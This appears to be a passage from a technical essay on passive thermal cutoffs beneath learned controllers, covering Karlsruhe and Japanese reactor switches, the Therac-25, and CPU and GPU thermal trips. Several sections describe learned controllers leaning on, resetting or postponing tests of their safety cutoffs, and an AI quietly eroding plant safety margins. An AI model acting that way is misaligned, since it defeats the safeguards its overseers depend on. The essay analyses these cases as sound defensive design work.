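The missing result matters because the lowest switch was in the strongest radiation. The specified lifetime dose was 3.1 × 10²¹ fast neutrons per square centimetre. Bojarsky and colleagues calculate that the middle switch received about 77% of that dose and the upper switch about 19%. They give no figure for the lowest switch, but its planned dose for 180 days was 5.1 × 10²¹, which scales to about 3.4 × 10²¹ for 120 days. So it was probably the only switch to receive the full lifetime dose, and the team couldn't trip it by heating. The IAEA's 2020 account of the experiment omits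 this and reports only that the switches remained fully operational.

The results for the other switches are strong, since even the widest spread, 4 °C, is only a tenth of the 40 °C between the operating and trip temperatures. A reactor can deliver years of radiation in a few months, but the team could not speed up the effects of heat in the same way. They wanted the switch to last 1,200 full-power days, but the longest test lasted 440 days. Separate experiments showed that the magnet material kept its strength for a time at up to 600 °C and then weakened quickly. The team expected the magnets in the switch to last several years, because their shape and the nearly closed iron circuit around them slow the decline.

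The design handles several faults safely. An ageing magnet drops the weight, and sodium that leaks into the housing short-circuits the supply, which also releases the rods. A jammed weight would be dangerous, because it could keep the circuit closed at any temperature. Bojarsky and colleagues rule out jamming because it never happened in their tests, but this gives weaker assurance than a design in which jamming is harmless. The tests also covered only the switch. The team assumed that jointed absorber rods would drop even into a badly bent channel, and did not test this in KNK II.

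### A reset coil can defeat the switch

Since the fallen weight can't return by itself, the Karlsruhe switch has an extra coil that lifts it by strengthening the magnets' pull. Reversing the current in the coil opposes the magnets and drops the weight, so operators can test the switch without heating it.

The same coil could disable the switch. If current kept flowing in the lifting direction, it could hold the weight up when the alloy got too hot. Someone could cause this by mistake and not notice, since the reactor would seem to be running normally.

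The designers prevented it by powering the coil from a capacitor, which a 20-volt supply charges through a 2,000-ohm resistor. When an operator connects the coil, the capacitor releases a short, strong pulse. If the connection stays closed, the resistor limits the steady current to at most 20 / 2,000 = 0.01 amperes, which Bojarsky and colleagues consider negligible. The circuit diagram shows a 4,400-microfarad capacitor, which would need roughly ten seconds to recharge most of the way between pulses.

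A reset channel could therefore be used to defeat a cutoff, so it needs as much scrutiny as the switch. If a learned controller can power the reset coil of a heater's cutoff, it can influence the switch as well as the power command, and the guarantee no longer holds. The safest arrangement gives the controller no connection to the coil. If a connection is unavoidable, a component like the Karlsruhe resistor has to limit the current whatever the program commands, and it must be impossible to bypass.

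Even a brief reset pulse is more dangerous in a heater than in a reactor. The absorber rods have fallen by the time anyone resets the Karlsruhe switch, and raising them takes a separate mechanism, but power returns to a heater as soon as the contacts close. A program that could send a pulse after every trip would in effect make the cutoff self-resetting.

An Indian design that does not use magnetism goes further in limiting human control. *Hydraulic Development of Passive Safety Shutdown System for Indian SFR* (Aggarwal, 2025) describes an absorber rod that the upward flow of sodium holds above the core. The rod drops when the flow falls below about half its normal rate. The design must prevent anyone from starting or stopping this action while the reactor is running. It must also keep the fallen rod down even if the flow rises to 110% of normal, so restarting the pumps can't reset it.

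### Japan's electromagnet

Japanese engineers combined the temperature sensor and the latch. In their self-actuated shutdown system, an electromagnet holds a control rod above the core, and part of the magnet's iron circuit is a temperature-sensitive alloy. At about 660 °C the alloy loses its magnetism and the rod drops. The design has no contacts that could weld, but the sodium has to heat a larger piece of metal than in the Karlsruhe switch.

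The IAEA reports a simulation of the system in a planned 1,500-megawatt reactor. In it, all the pumps fail, the flow halves in 6.5 seconds, and the electronic protection does not act. The hot sodium takes 1.3 seconds to reach the magnets. Four of the magnets heat up 1.0 second behind the sodium, and the one at the centre of the core heats up 3.4 seconds behind it. The four release their rods 11.9 seconds after the pumps fail, and the central one releases its rod at 13.3 seconds. The rods then take about 1.5 seconds to go most of the way in.

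In the simulation the sodium peaked at 969 °C, and the designers concluded that it would not boil in bulk. The margin was probably small. The same report uses 960 °C as the boiling point of sodium in a Russian reactor, although the boiling point depends on pressure. With so little time available, the outcome could change if the alloy took a few seconds longer to heat.

The Japanese team has tested whether the device would hold its rod reliably in a working reactor, where an unexpected drop would interrupt the plant's operation. In *Demonstration of Control Rod Holding Stability of the Self Actuated Shutdown System*, Takamatsu, Sekine and colleagues (2007) ran reduced-scale equipment through two operating cycles of Joyo, an experimental fast reactor, exposing the magnet to heat, radiation and flowing sodium. The magnet held, and the drive mechanism could reconnect to a separated rod and pull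 it back up. This was good evidence against false trips, but it didn't show that the magnet would release the rod in an accident.

Later work has focused on getting heat to the alloy. The magnet has 45 fins to speed up heating, and a guide called a flow collector directs sodium onto them. Aizawa, Hiyama and colleagues (2023) built a full-scale model, mostly of transparent acrylic, and ran water through it. Water entered the fins at about 60% of the speed at which it left the fuel assembly. The flow pattern stayed almost the same as the outlet speed varied from 0.26 to 1.55 metres per second, which is reassuring because the device must work while the flow is falling after a pump failure.

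The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *Developing a Self-Actuated Shutdown System (SASS) for Sodium-Cooled Fast Reactors* (2025) reports later measurements of water flow in the narrow gaps between the fins. The flow was faster in the gaps than upstream of the magnet, slowed towards the far end, and separated from the edge of the collector. The agency wants these data to check the computer models that predict how the device would perform.

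Water experiments can show where the coolant goes, but sodium conducts heat far better than water. Shimada, Kameyama and colleagues therefore tested the device's response to temperature in a sodium loop owned by Mitsubishi Heavy Industries (*Study on performance evaluation of Self-Actuated Shutdown System (SASS)*, 2023). None of these experiments used hot coolant to release a full-size rod in an operating reactor. December 2025 slides from Japan's economy ministry, METI, still list the system among about 100 R&D items for a planned demonstration reactor.

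Passive shutdown can be tested on a whole reactor. The IAEA describes a test at Experimental Breeder Reactor II in the United States, where operators stopped the pumps at full power and left the control rods up. The sodium leaving the core heated by about 200 °C in 30 seconds. The core's parts then expanded enough to let more neutrons escape, and the power fell without any special device. The test showed how a small reactor with metal fuel behaves, and it provides little evidence about a magnetic latch. Curie-point systems lack this kind of whole-reactor evidence.

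### False trips, poor placement and ageing

Lowering a shutdown device's trip temperature makes it act sooner but also makes false trips from ordinary fluctuations more likely. The Karlsruhe switch has a margin of 40 °C between normal operation and its trip point. The trip point varies so little that the designers could choose almost any margin. The right margin depends on how much the sodium temperature varies in events that the main protection can handle.

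Placement is harder to get right. A switch above one fuel element may respond late, or not at all, if a blockage overheats another element. The IAEA suggests spreading simple thermostatic switches over the core. If they were wired in series, any one of them could cut the current, so ten switches would cause about ten times as many false shutdowns as one.

The IAEA lists several ways the alloy in a magnetic latch might fail to lose its magnetism in time. Changes in flow can keep the alloy too cool, magnetic particles from the coolant can build up in the gap, and the alloy's Curie temperature can drift upward, which raises the trip temperature. Even after the magnetism has gone, the magnet may stick to the rod. Some of these faults would not show in normal operation, because the latch would still hold.

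A working latch may also keep some of its pull above its Curie temperature. Russian engineers built one around a permanent magnet and an alloy with a Curie temperature of 620 °C. The IAEA reports that in gas it could hold 8.2 kg at room temperature and still held 2.8 kg at 680 °C, so a rod lighter than 2.8 kg would not have dropped. Designers therefore have to check the load at both ends of the temperature range.

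Regular testing can reveal some of these faults, but the Karlsruhe coil tests only part of the system. It can confirm that the weight can fall, the circuit can open and the rods can drop, but not that hot sodium would reach the alloy or that the alloy would still lose its magnetism near 600 °C. An operator would have to heat the switch to test those, as the team did in its experiments. A household heater would have the same gap if its cutoff had a test button that moved the contacts directly.

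### How much safety a backup adds

The IAEA cites a goal of less than one failure to shut down in 100 million demands, or 10⁻⁸. It takes the main protection system's chance of failure as about 10⁻⁶ and concludes that the passive backup should fail no more than once in 100 demands:

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸

Multiplying in this way assumes that the backup is no more likely to fail when the main system has failed than at any other time. A common-cause failure, such as a distorted core that jams all the rods, breaks this assumption. Let β be the share of main-system failures whose cause also disables the backup, and let *q* be the backup's chance of failing in the remaining cases. The chance that both fail is

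10⁻⁶ × [β + (1 − β) × *q*]

If β is 10% and *q* is 10⁻², the result is 1.09 × 10⁻⁷, roughly eleven times the chance without shared causes. The 10% is only an illustration, but the effect is large even for smaller values of β.

| Main-system failures that also disable the backup (β) | Both fail, if *q* = 10⁻² | Both fail, if *q* = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
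| 10% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

With β at 10%, making the backup a hundred times more reliable improves the total by less than a tenth. Removing the shared cause would be much more useful.

The Japanese designers concluded that they didn't need to consider common-cause failures between the active and passive systems, because the magnet releases its rod without a signal from the electronics. That is a good argument against a shared signal failure, but both systems still have to get solid rods into the core, which the IAEA lists as a drawback of Curie-point latches. The Japanese rods have one flexible joint and the Karlsruhe rods have several, so that they can pass through a bent channel. The joints should make jamming less likely, but they don't make the two systems independent.

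The same reasoning applies to a heater. If the magnetic switch only cut the current to the coil of the relay that the learned controller uses, neither the switch nor the controller could turn the heater off once the relay's contacts had welded shut. A magnetic switch that interrupts the heater's current directly does not depend on that relay.

An advantage of a 10⁻² target is that engineers can test it. If a device trips correctly *n* times in a row, the usual 95% upper limit on its chance of failure is about 3/*n*. About 300 trips without a failure would therefore support a figure of 10⁻², while 10⁻⁶ would take about three million. The trips would have to represent real conditions and include old switches as well as new ones.

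Aggarwal reports raising and releasing the Indian rod about 100 times in water. If every release succeeded, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 3%, which still wouldn't meet the target. Bojarsky and colleagues report that the switches they could heat never failed to trip, but they don't give the total number of trips.

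## What would a thermal cutoff add beneath a learned controller of physical equipment?

A cutoff can keep one part of a machine below one temperature even if nobody can predict what the controller above it will do. But a misplaced sensor, a reset coil left on, or a relay shared by both systems would be enough to remove that guarantee. The five conditions below cover these cases. They are inferred from the soldering irons and reactor switches, not taken from a standard.

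1. The cutoff trips on the hazard itself. In a heater, the alloy responds to the heat that would start a fire.
2. It acts directly on the energy the hazard needs. The switch breaks the heater's own current instead of sending a request to the controller.
3. The controller can't change its threshold, reset it or bypass it. The alloy's composition fixes the threshold, but a wire from the program to a reset coil could still defeat the switch.
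4. Its tripped state is safe. Most households can put up with a cold heater for an evening, but some equipment becomes dangerous when it loses power.
5. It acts before the damage is done. The trip temperature, plus any further rise while the switch responds, must stay below the temperature at which something burns or melts.

A cutoff that meets all five can still break, since contacts can weld and moving parts can jam.

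None of the conditions involves the controller's program, so an engineer doesn't have to analyse the cutoff again when the controller is trained further, as long as the wiring and the maximum power stay the same.

### The Therac-25

Designers had removed much of this protection from the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. One programmer wrote its software by hand, so the accidents are evidence about software in general, not about machine learning.

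Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), which made the Therac-25, had earlier built the Therac-20 with a French partner. Leveson and Turner (1993) explain in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that the Therac-20's computer merely added convenience to hardware that could run without it. Independent circuits monitored the electron beam's scanning, and mechanical interlocks guarded against unsafe operation. For the Therac-25, AECL chose to leave out some of this hardware and rely more on software.

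The error behind two overdoses in Tyler, Texas, depended on timing. An operator entered the beam type and energy, moved the cursor to the command line, went back up to correct the entry, and returned, all within 8 seconds. The machine needed about 8 seconds to set its magnets, and for most of that time the program did not register corrections. One part of the program then positioned the turntable according to the new entry, while the beam settings still came from the old one. The program apparently did not check whether the two matched.

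The Therac-20 contained the same error. A physicist whose students used one noticed that fuses tended to blow when the settings were edited in certain unusual ways, and he traced this to the bug. The machine's protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on, and Leveson and Turner call the error "just a nuisance" on that machine. AECL had left these interlocks out of the Therac-25, where the same error injured people. The two machines differed in other ways too, but few accidents allow such a close comparison.

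The Therac-25 measured the dose with sensors called ion chambers, but the unspread beam was so intense that it saturated them, and they indicated a low dose during a massive overdose. The first condition therefore requires a sensor that still works in an accident, when conditions may be far outside its normal range. A Curie-point alloy meets this requirement well because it doesn't become strongly magnetic again as it gets even hotter.

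AECL's repairs included something close to a latching cutoff, meaning one that stays tripped until a person resets it. A new circuit, independent of the software, blocked the beam trigger after a single pulse of radiation above a fixed threshold. The old software had required three high readings in a row, which took 300 milliseconds. Only administrative staff could reset the new circuit. It still took its signal from the ion chambers, so its threshold had to be below the level at which they saturated.

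After another overdose, at Yakima in Washington State, exposed a different software fault, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also required a hardware interlock to confirm the turntable's position before the beam came on. Its staff doubted that anyone could find every fault in the program. Leveson and Turner agree, and add that hardware usually fails in fewer ways than software, which makes protection against its failures easier to build. They don't suggest that hardware alone would have been enough. The final plan included more than 20 changes to the equipment and the software, along with changes to the manuals.

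Before the accidents, AECL's 1983 safety analysis had put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at only 10⁻¹¹, but the calculation left out programming errors. In *The Therac-25*, a 30-year retrospective, Leveson (2017) reports that software still often replaces hardware backups in medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants. She adds that where hardware backups remain, software often controls them, which would break the third condition.

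### How hot the heater would get

For a heater, a short calculation gives the size of the guarantee. Let *T* be the temperature of the heated part and *T*a that of its surroundings. *C* is the energy needed to warm the part by one degree, and *G* is the power it loses for each degree above its surroundings. Then

*C* × d*T*/d*t* = *P* − *G* × (*T* − *T*a)

The left side is the rate at which the part stores heat, and the right side is the power coming in minus the power leaking out. The illustrative constants are *P* = 55 W, *G* = 0.05 W/K, *C* = 20 J/K and *T*a = 20 °C. With these values, holding the part at 370 °C takes 17.5 W, which is within the range for Weller's 55-watt iron at idle.

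If the controller sticks at full power with no cutoff, the temperature rises until the losses equal 55 W:

*T* = 20 + 55 / 0.05 = 1,120 °C

The part approaches 1,120 °C with a time constant of *C*/*G* = 400 seconds, and passes 370 °C after about two and a half minutes. A real heater would probably never get that hot, because it would lose more heat by radiation than the equation accounts for, burn out, or start a fire.

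Now add a cutoff that trips at 370 °C but takes 2 seconds to break the current. At 370 °C and full power, the part is warming at

(55 − 0.05 × 350) / 20 ≈ 1.9 °C per second

so it overshoots by about 4 °C before it starts to cool. No command can produce a larger overshoot in this model, because the program can't ask for more than full power. The physical arrangement matters much more than the program does.

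| Arrangement, at full power | Overshoot past 370 °C |
|---|---|
| As above | 4 °C |
| A blanket stops all heat loss (*G* = 0) | 5.5 °C |
| Twice the power (110 W) | 9 °C |
| Alloy in poor contact, so the lag is 20 seconds | 37 °C |
| A much lighter part (*C* = 2 J/K) | 37 °C |

Throwing a blanket over the heater raises the peak temperature by only a degree or two, but loose contact between the alloy and the hot part raises it by more than 30 degrees. The model also assumes the heater has a single temperature. In practice, the heating element is hotter than the part around it, and some of its stored heat will flow outwards after the current stops. A manufacturer would have to measure this heat flow on the finished product.

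### A controller that leans on its cutoff

Suppose a learned controller's reward depends only on how quickly a soldering station finishes its joints. A hotter tip recovers faster after touching cold metal. If the cutoff resets itself, training may well lead the controller to command full power all the time, since the cutoff stops the tip from overheating and the reward doesn't count its trips. This can happen even if the controller has no representation of the cutoff, because training only has to reinforce whatever commands came before high rewards.

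The cutoff is then regulating the heater's temperature, although it should act rarely or never. With the constants above and a switch that closes again at 360 °C, the contacts would open every 26 seconds, or about 3,300 times a day. If the switch stuck closed once in a million operations, that would happen after about 300 days on average. The heater's temperature would then rise towards 1,120 °C, because the controller had never learned to turn the power down.

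Robotics researchers have found the same kind of dependence with safety filters. A safety filter is a program that checks each action a controller proposes and replaces any that looks unsafe with the nearest safe one. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained controllers to fly a simulated drone around a figure of eight in five seconds. The permitted space was 5% smaller than the figure, so a drone that followed the figure exactly would leave the permitted space.

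They trained some controllers with the filter running and subtracted a penalty from the reward in proportion to the square of each correction. They then tested every controller with and without the filter. The scores below are averages out of a possible 250.

| How the controller trained | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
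| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a weak penalty, the controllers flew well when the filter corrected them but almost completely failed without it. A penalty weight of 10 removed the difference in average score, but lowered the score by about 2% relative to the best filtered result. The filter was still necessary, because results without it varied far more from flight to flight and every type of controller broke the limits at least sometimes.

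Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues don't regard dependence as a problem if the filter always stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) supports this view. It proves that a controller can train without regard for safety and still reach the best safe performance, if the filter blocks every unsafe action and nothing else. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) build on this result for robots but warn that their filter, a trained network, only approximates a perfect one. They call its judgement of safety an estimate, not a formal certificate.

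The theory doesn't carry over to the heater, because the proof assumes that the filter works just as well however often it acts. That is true of a program, but the heater's contacts wear out with use.

One remedy is to train the controller to stay clear of its limits. Designers can penalise corrections, and they can also add a training term that pulls each proposed action towards the one the filter would allow. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses such a term. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), controllers that train with the filter on learn to avoid needless overrides because they experience the consequences of each one. But a self-resetting cutoff has hardly any consequences for the soldering controller, since the tip cools by only a few degrees before the power comes back.

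A latching cutoff set above the working range is a better remedy because it doesn't depend on the training having worked. The tip might normally run at up to 340 °C, with a programmed limit at 350 °C and the cutoff at 370 °C. The heater stays off after a trip, so the contacts can't cycle thousands of times a day, and the loss of heat shows that something is wrong.

If the latch is also part of the training, it changes what the controller learns. Suppose that each step normally earns a reward of 1 and that γ, the discount on future rewards, is 0.99. The discounted sum of all rewards is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. Running hotter might earn 1.1 per step, with a chance *p* at each step of a trip that ends the rewards for good. The sum is then

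1.1 / (1 − 0.99 × (1 − *p*))

This falls below 100 once *p* exceeds about 0.001. A controller that gains 10% by running hotter does worse overall if it trips the latch more than about once in 1,000 steps. With a self-resetting switch, it could trip the switch repeatedly and still do better overall.

A latching cutoff halts work until someone resets it, and staff who face frequent false trips may start pressing the reset button without looking for the cause. A cutoff that trips often in normal use is set too low. The remedy is to widen the margin or fix the controller, because making the cutoff self-resetting would only hide the problem.

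### Data-centre cooling, where cutting the power is dangerous

Learned controllers already run some large cooling plants. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) described a system that directly controlled cooling in several of Google's data centres. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature, and the system chose the most efficient combination that met its safety constraints.

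This is a learned controller because its networks learned from data. However, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that no public primary source confirms that it uses reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind the heating controllers described earlier. Google reported that the energy savings grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months. Its engineers chose to keep the system within a narrow operating range, even though this meant smaller savings.

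Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The AI system estimates its confidence in each action and discards the doubtful ones. It checks the rest against limits set by the operators, and the data centre's local control system checks them again before carrying them out. The cloud software and the plant communicate constantly, and a monitor checks for violations. If one occurs, the plant automatically and gradually switches to a neutral state. Conventional rules can take over from the AI, and the operators can override it at any time.

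None of these safeguards cuts the power to the cooling plant, because that would make the servers overheat. In the heater equation, the controller sets *P*, the heat coming in. In a data centre, the servers produce the heat and the cooling plant determines *G*, how fast it can leave. A cutoff makes a heater safe by stopping *P*, but on the cooling plant it would push *G* towards zero while *P* stayed the same.

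The danger also affects how people train such controllers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) warns that learning by trial and error on a live plant may overheat the servers and shut them down, so it trains its controller on a simulation first.

A thermal cutoff could still protect the building if it cut the servers' power. That would satisfy the second condition, but it would interrupt whatever the servers were doing, and some of that work may be critical to safety. Alternatively, a temperature switch could force the cooling to full, for example with a spring-loaded valve, which would be wasteful but safe. Someone has to work out which state is safe for each machine, and that may change with the circumstances.

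Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind took a similar approach in later trials with Trane Technologies, a building-controls company, at two commercial buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13%. The learned controller only set targets for the existing controllers to follow, and it handed control back to them when it had no safe action available.

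FLUIX (2026), which sells cooling software, announced that its AI had directly controlled the cooling at a data centre in Knoxville, Tennessee, for several months, within limits that the operators set. It reports that conditions always stayed within the site's service agreements. This comes from a press release, and the energy savings in it are modelled. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in full-scale data centres as still at an early stage, so the operating record is short.

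Some machines have no safe state to fall back on. If a thermal cutoff stops power to a walking robot, the robot falls over, perhaps onto someone, and the cutoff can't control the direction of the fall. Zhang and colleagues trained a humanoid robot to keep clear of a region that stood for a person. The robot kept its balance after a light push, but after a strong one it gave up its balance and fell away from that region. Their filter predicts the worst harm that would follow each action and, when every option breaks the limit, chooses the action with the least predicted harm. In a simulated walking test, the robot stayed safe 99.95% of the time and kept 97% of the score it could earn without a filter.

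### Software monitors cover more hazards

Where switching off isn't safe, the usual alternative is the Simplex architecture, which its designers meant for testing new controllers on dangerous equipment. It pairs a high-performance controller that nobody fully trusts with a simpler program that can stop or stabilise the machine, and a monitor switches control between them.

In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) built this arrangement for neural networks and tested it on a rover and a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor balances upright by swinging an arm. They treat the network as untrustworthy by definition. The network runs under Linux in one part of a chip, while the monitor and the simple controller run in another. A small program called a hypervisor keeps the two parts separate.

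For the pendulum, the monitor uses a mathematical estimate of the states from which the simple controller can recover. It has to switch to that controller before the rod leans too far or moves too fast for any controller to save it. The rover was too complicated for this analysis, so the team gave it a safety envelope, a set of limits on variables such as speed and distance from obstacles.

In the tests, the fallback kept faults in the network from making the machine fail. A magnetic cutoff would have been useless for the pendulum, because the rod falls when the motor stops. The table compares the two approaches on the five conditions.

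| Condition | Magnetic cutoff on a heater | Simplex monitor on a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Trips on the hazard itself | Yes, but only for heat at one spot | For any hazard that engineers have defined and the sensors can measure |
| Acts on the energy | Breaks the current | Replaces the commands and leaves the motors powered |
| Out of the controller's reach | Yes, if no wire leads to the reset or a bypass | Yes, if the hypervisor works and its settings are correct |
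| Safe once tripped | Only where "off" is safe | Can brake, balance or slow down |
| Acts in time | Follows from the maximum power and the lag | Depends on the model, the sensors and the software's delays |

All of the monitor's advantages depend on working sensors and correct code. A faulty distance sensor can make a rover's surroundings look clear, much as the saturated ion chambers made an overdose look small. Nesti and colleagues also point out that switching back and forth between two controllers can make a machine unstable, and that designers must measure the delay between the two parts of the chip and allow for it. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), researchers studying safety filters have given relatively little attention to how and when the fallback should take over.

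Delay matters for slower systems too. Google's cloud system checks its sensors every five minutes. A controller with that interval would be far too slow for the example heater, which would go from room temperature to about 600 °C between readings. The data centre can tolerate the interval partly because a local control system sits beneath the cloud software.

The monitor and the network also share a chip, so a fault in that chip could disable both. A cutoff adds the most protection against this kind of failure. In a heater, a monitor could handle drifting sensors, odd commands and rooms that get too warm for comfort, while a magnetic switch could cut the power if the heater overheated because the whole chip had failed with the power on. The switch would guard against only that hazard, but it would work even if the computer failed.

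### Advice for industrial plants

Engineers in chemical plants and refineries have long separated the system that runs a process from the one that shuts it down. Learned controllers give them a reason to weaken that separation, because an AI with access to more of the plant can optimise more of it. Functional safety, the engineering of protective systems, also developed around equipment that responds the same way every time. Andrew Johnson, a functional-safety specialist at the chip designer Imagination Technologies, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Limiting AI/ML Tools To Ensure Physical AI Safety, Security* that moving to statistical systems makes the work far more complex.

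Koelemij (2026) gives the most direct advice in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*. He is a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, but his article is not a standard. He thinks an AI may advise, coordinate and optimise if people can limit and override it, but it should never be able to change trip settings or shutdown logic, suppress a safety function or bypass a safeguard. He also thinks protective systems should behave predictably, and that engineers should test them independently and keep them separate from anything that learns.

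This is the third condition in process-plant terms. Koelemij's reasoning also resembles the case for the magnetic switch. In process safety, engineers assume that every operator, sensor and program will eventually be wrong, so they check whether the plant stays safe when that happens. He distinguishes what an AI is capable of from what it has the authority to change, and argues that the risk comes from the combination. A cutoff removes part of the controller's authority without changing its capability.

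Not everyone would exclude learning from the protective layer. In the same Semiconductor Engineering article, Dana Neustadter of Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, sees benefits in using one AI as a security monitor for others, if the monitor is isolated well enough that nobody can tamper with it. Isolation would meet the third condition, but it wouldn't make the monitor's judgements correct, so an AI monitor is easier to justify as an extra layer above something simpler.

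Koelemij also describes a failure that a cutoff only partly handles, in which a manipulated AI makes a series of small, individually plausible changes that together use up the plant's safety margin. A thermal cutoff would trip at the same temperature however gradually the controller approached it. But the controller could hold the process just below that temperature for months, ageing the equipment without causing a trip.

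He includes delayed maintenance among the possible changes, and this could affect the cutoff itself. If a learned system schedules a plant's maintenance and is rewarded for keeping the plant running, it would have a reason to keep postponing the cutoff's test, because heating the cutoff to check that it still trips means stopping production. The system could weaken the protection this way without any connection to the switch, so the test schedule, like the reset, has to be outside its control.

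## Do computer chips already have a thermal cutoff that software cannot override?

Modern processors have an emergency trip that shuts them down at a preset temperature, and the operating system can't switch it off. This is close to what the example heater needed. But the trip is an electronic circuit that needs power to work and relies on other parts of the computer to cut the chip's supply. In some computers, firmware (built-in software that runs beneath the operating system) can also change the settings of a related trip.

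### Layers of protection in a processor

Intel (2026) describes several layers of thermal protection in the datasheet for its Core Series 3 processors. Most use digital sensors on the silicon, close to the circuits that produce the heat. The # in Intel's signal names means the signal is active when its voltage is low. The BIOS is the firmware that starts the computer.

| Layer | When it acts | What runs it | Who can change the temperature |
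|---|---|---|---|
| Skin temperature control | The outside of the computer gets too warm | A machine-learning algorithm in the processor | The computer's maker, through firmware |
| SOCHOT# warning | The chip passes a programmed limit | The processor, which checks once a second | The BIOS |
| Throttling | 100 °C | The processor, without the operating system | Software can lower it but not raise it |
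| Critical-temperature warning | The chip stays hot despite throttling | The processor warns the operating system, which should shut down | Not a user setting |
| THERMTRIP# | About 125 °C | A sensor and trip circuit in the processor | Preset at the factory |

Throttling means slowing the chip to reduce its heat. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to *V*² × *f*, where *V* is the voltage and *f* the clock frequency. If the chip halves its frequency and lowers its voltage by 20%, that power falls to 0.8² × 0.5 = 32% of its former value. If the chip is still too hot at its lowest frequency and voltage, it stops the clock for three-quarters of every 32-microsecond period.

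Throttling is always enabled. A program with enough privileges can make it start at a lower temperature but can't raise the factory-calibrated maximum, which is a good rule for any protective setting. On an earlier generation of processors, Intel also provides a lock that makes the whole temperature setting read-only.

Other parts of the computer can also trigger throttling. Earlier Intel processors had a signal called PROCHOT ("processor hot"). The chip activated it on reaching its temperature limit, and outside circuits could activate it too. In the 2026 datasheet, the "Processor Hot" signal is FORCEPR#, which works only as an input. A motherboard designer can use it to slow the processor when the nearby voltage regulator overheats.

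At about 125 °C, according to Intel, the processor stops executing instructions and activates an emergency shutdown signal called THERMTRIP#. Within a microsecond, power-management circuits signal the motherboard to turn off the main power supplies. An ordinary shutdown involves an exchange of messages between components, but Intel skips this step because an overheating component might not be able to reply. The circuit ignores pulses shorter than 25 nanoseconds so that electrical noise doesn't shut down the computer.

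In a manual for earlier processors, Intel describes the same kind of trip as always enabled, with a temperature preset at the factory. The trip works whether or not throttling is on.

The skin temperature control is a learned controller with fixed protection beneath it, much as in the heater example. Its algorithm keeps adjusting how the processor throttles so that the computer's surface doesn't get too warm to touch. If it learned badly, the 100 °C throttling and the 125 °C trip would still protect the chip, but not the user, because a laptop's case can burn skin while the chip inside is well below 100 °C.

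A computer can also restart after a thermal trip without a person resetting it. Intel's list of events that can wake the computer after a trip includes the power button and a wake-up signal from the network. A program running on several computers could therefore restart one that had tripped, if the owner had enabled network wake-up on it. The trip would still work after the restart, but the chip might be running again before anyone had checked why it overheated.

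### Data-centre GPUs

Most large AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which have similar layers of thermal protection. For the H100, a data-centre GPU, NVIDIA (2022) defines each step relative to a temperature limit. Software starts to slow the chip at the limit. The hardware halves the clock frequency at 2 °C above the limit and shuts the GPU down at 5 °C above it. NVIDIA calls the two hardware steps "hardware slowdown" and "hardware shutdown", and they correspond roughly to PROCHOT and THERMTRIP.

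Users' logs on NVIDIA's developer forum show how the figures vary.

| GPU | Highest operating temperature | Hardware slowdown | Hardware shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla T4, in *Clock/Performance of Tesla T4 on linux* | 85 °C | 93 °C | 96 °C |
| H100 PCIe | Its limit | Limit + 2 °C | Limit + 5 °C |
| An unnamed model, in *Nvidia-smi GPU T.Limit/ GPU Shutdown T.Limit Temp* | Its limit | Limit + 2 °C | Limit + 7 °C |

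Owners have some control over the lower layers. They can choose the temperature the cooling aims for, within a range the GPU allows, according to a reply in another forum thread, *Nvidia-smi GPU target temperature / Maximum Operating Temperature*. The slowdown threshold, by contrast, is specific to each GPU model, and the hardware engages the slowdown, according to NVIDIA's *Runbook* for a monitoring tool. The monitoring software only compares the GPU's temperature with that threshold and raises an alarm.

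A "hardware" slowdown doesn't depend on the operating system or the driver, but it may still depend on the GPU's own firmware. NVIDIA's product brief doesn't specify whether a fixed circuit or the firmware holds the thresholds. The H100 supports secure boot, which should stop it from running firmware that NVIDIA hasn't approved. That protects the thresholds from an intruder, but it doesn't stop NVIDIA from changing them in an update.

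Slowdowns happen in ordinary use. Dell's *PowerEdge* support article for a server with four A100 GPUs warns that the chips may reach 85 °C under full load and throttle if the room is warmer than 28 °C. Dell also describes H100 servers that can slow their GPUs with a "power brake", as an outside circuit can slow a processor with FORCEPR#.

### What happened when the heatsinks came off

Processors didn't always have these protections. In 2001, Tom's Hardware's *Hot Spot* tested four processors by starting the game *Quake III Arena* on each and pulling off the heatsink, the block of metal that carries heat away from the chip.

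| Processor | Thermal protection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Pentium 4, 2 GHz | Throttling and shutdown on the chip | Slowed down and lost no data |
| Intel Pentium III, 1 GHz | Shutdown on the chip | Stopped after a few seconds, but worked again after a restart |
| AMD Athlon, 1.4 GHz | None | Died in less than a second and reached 370 °C |
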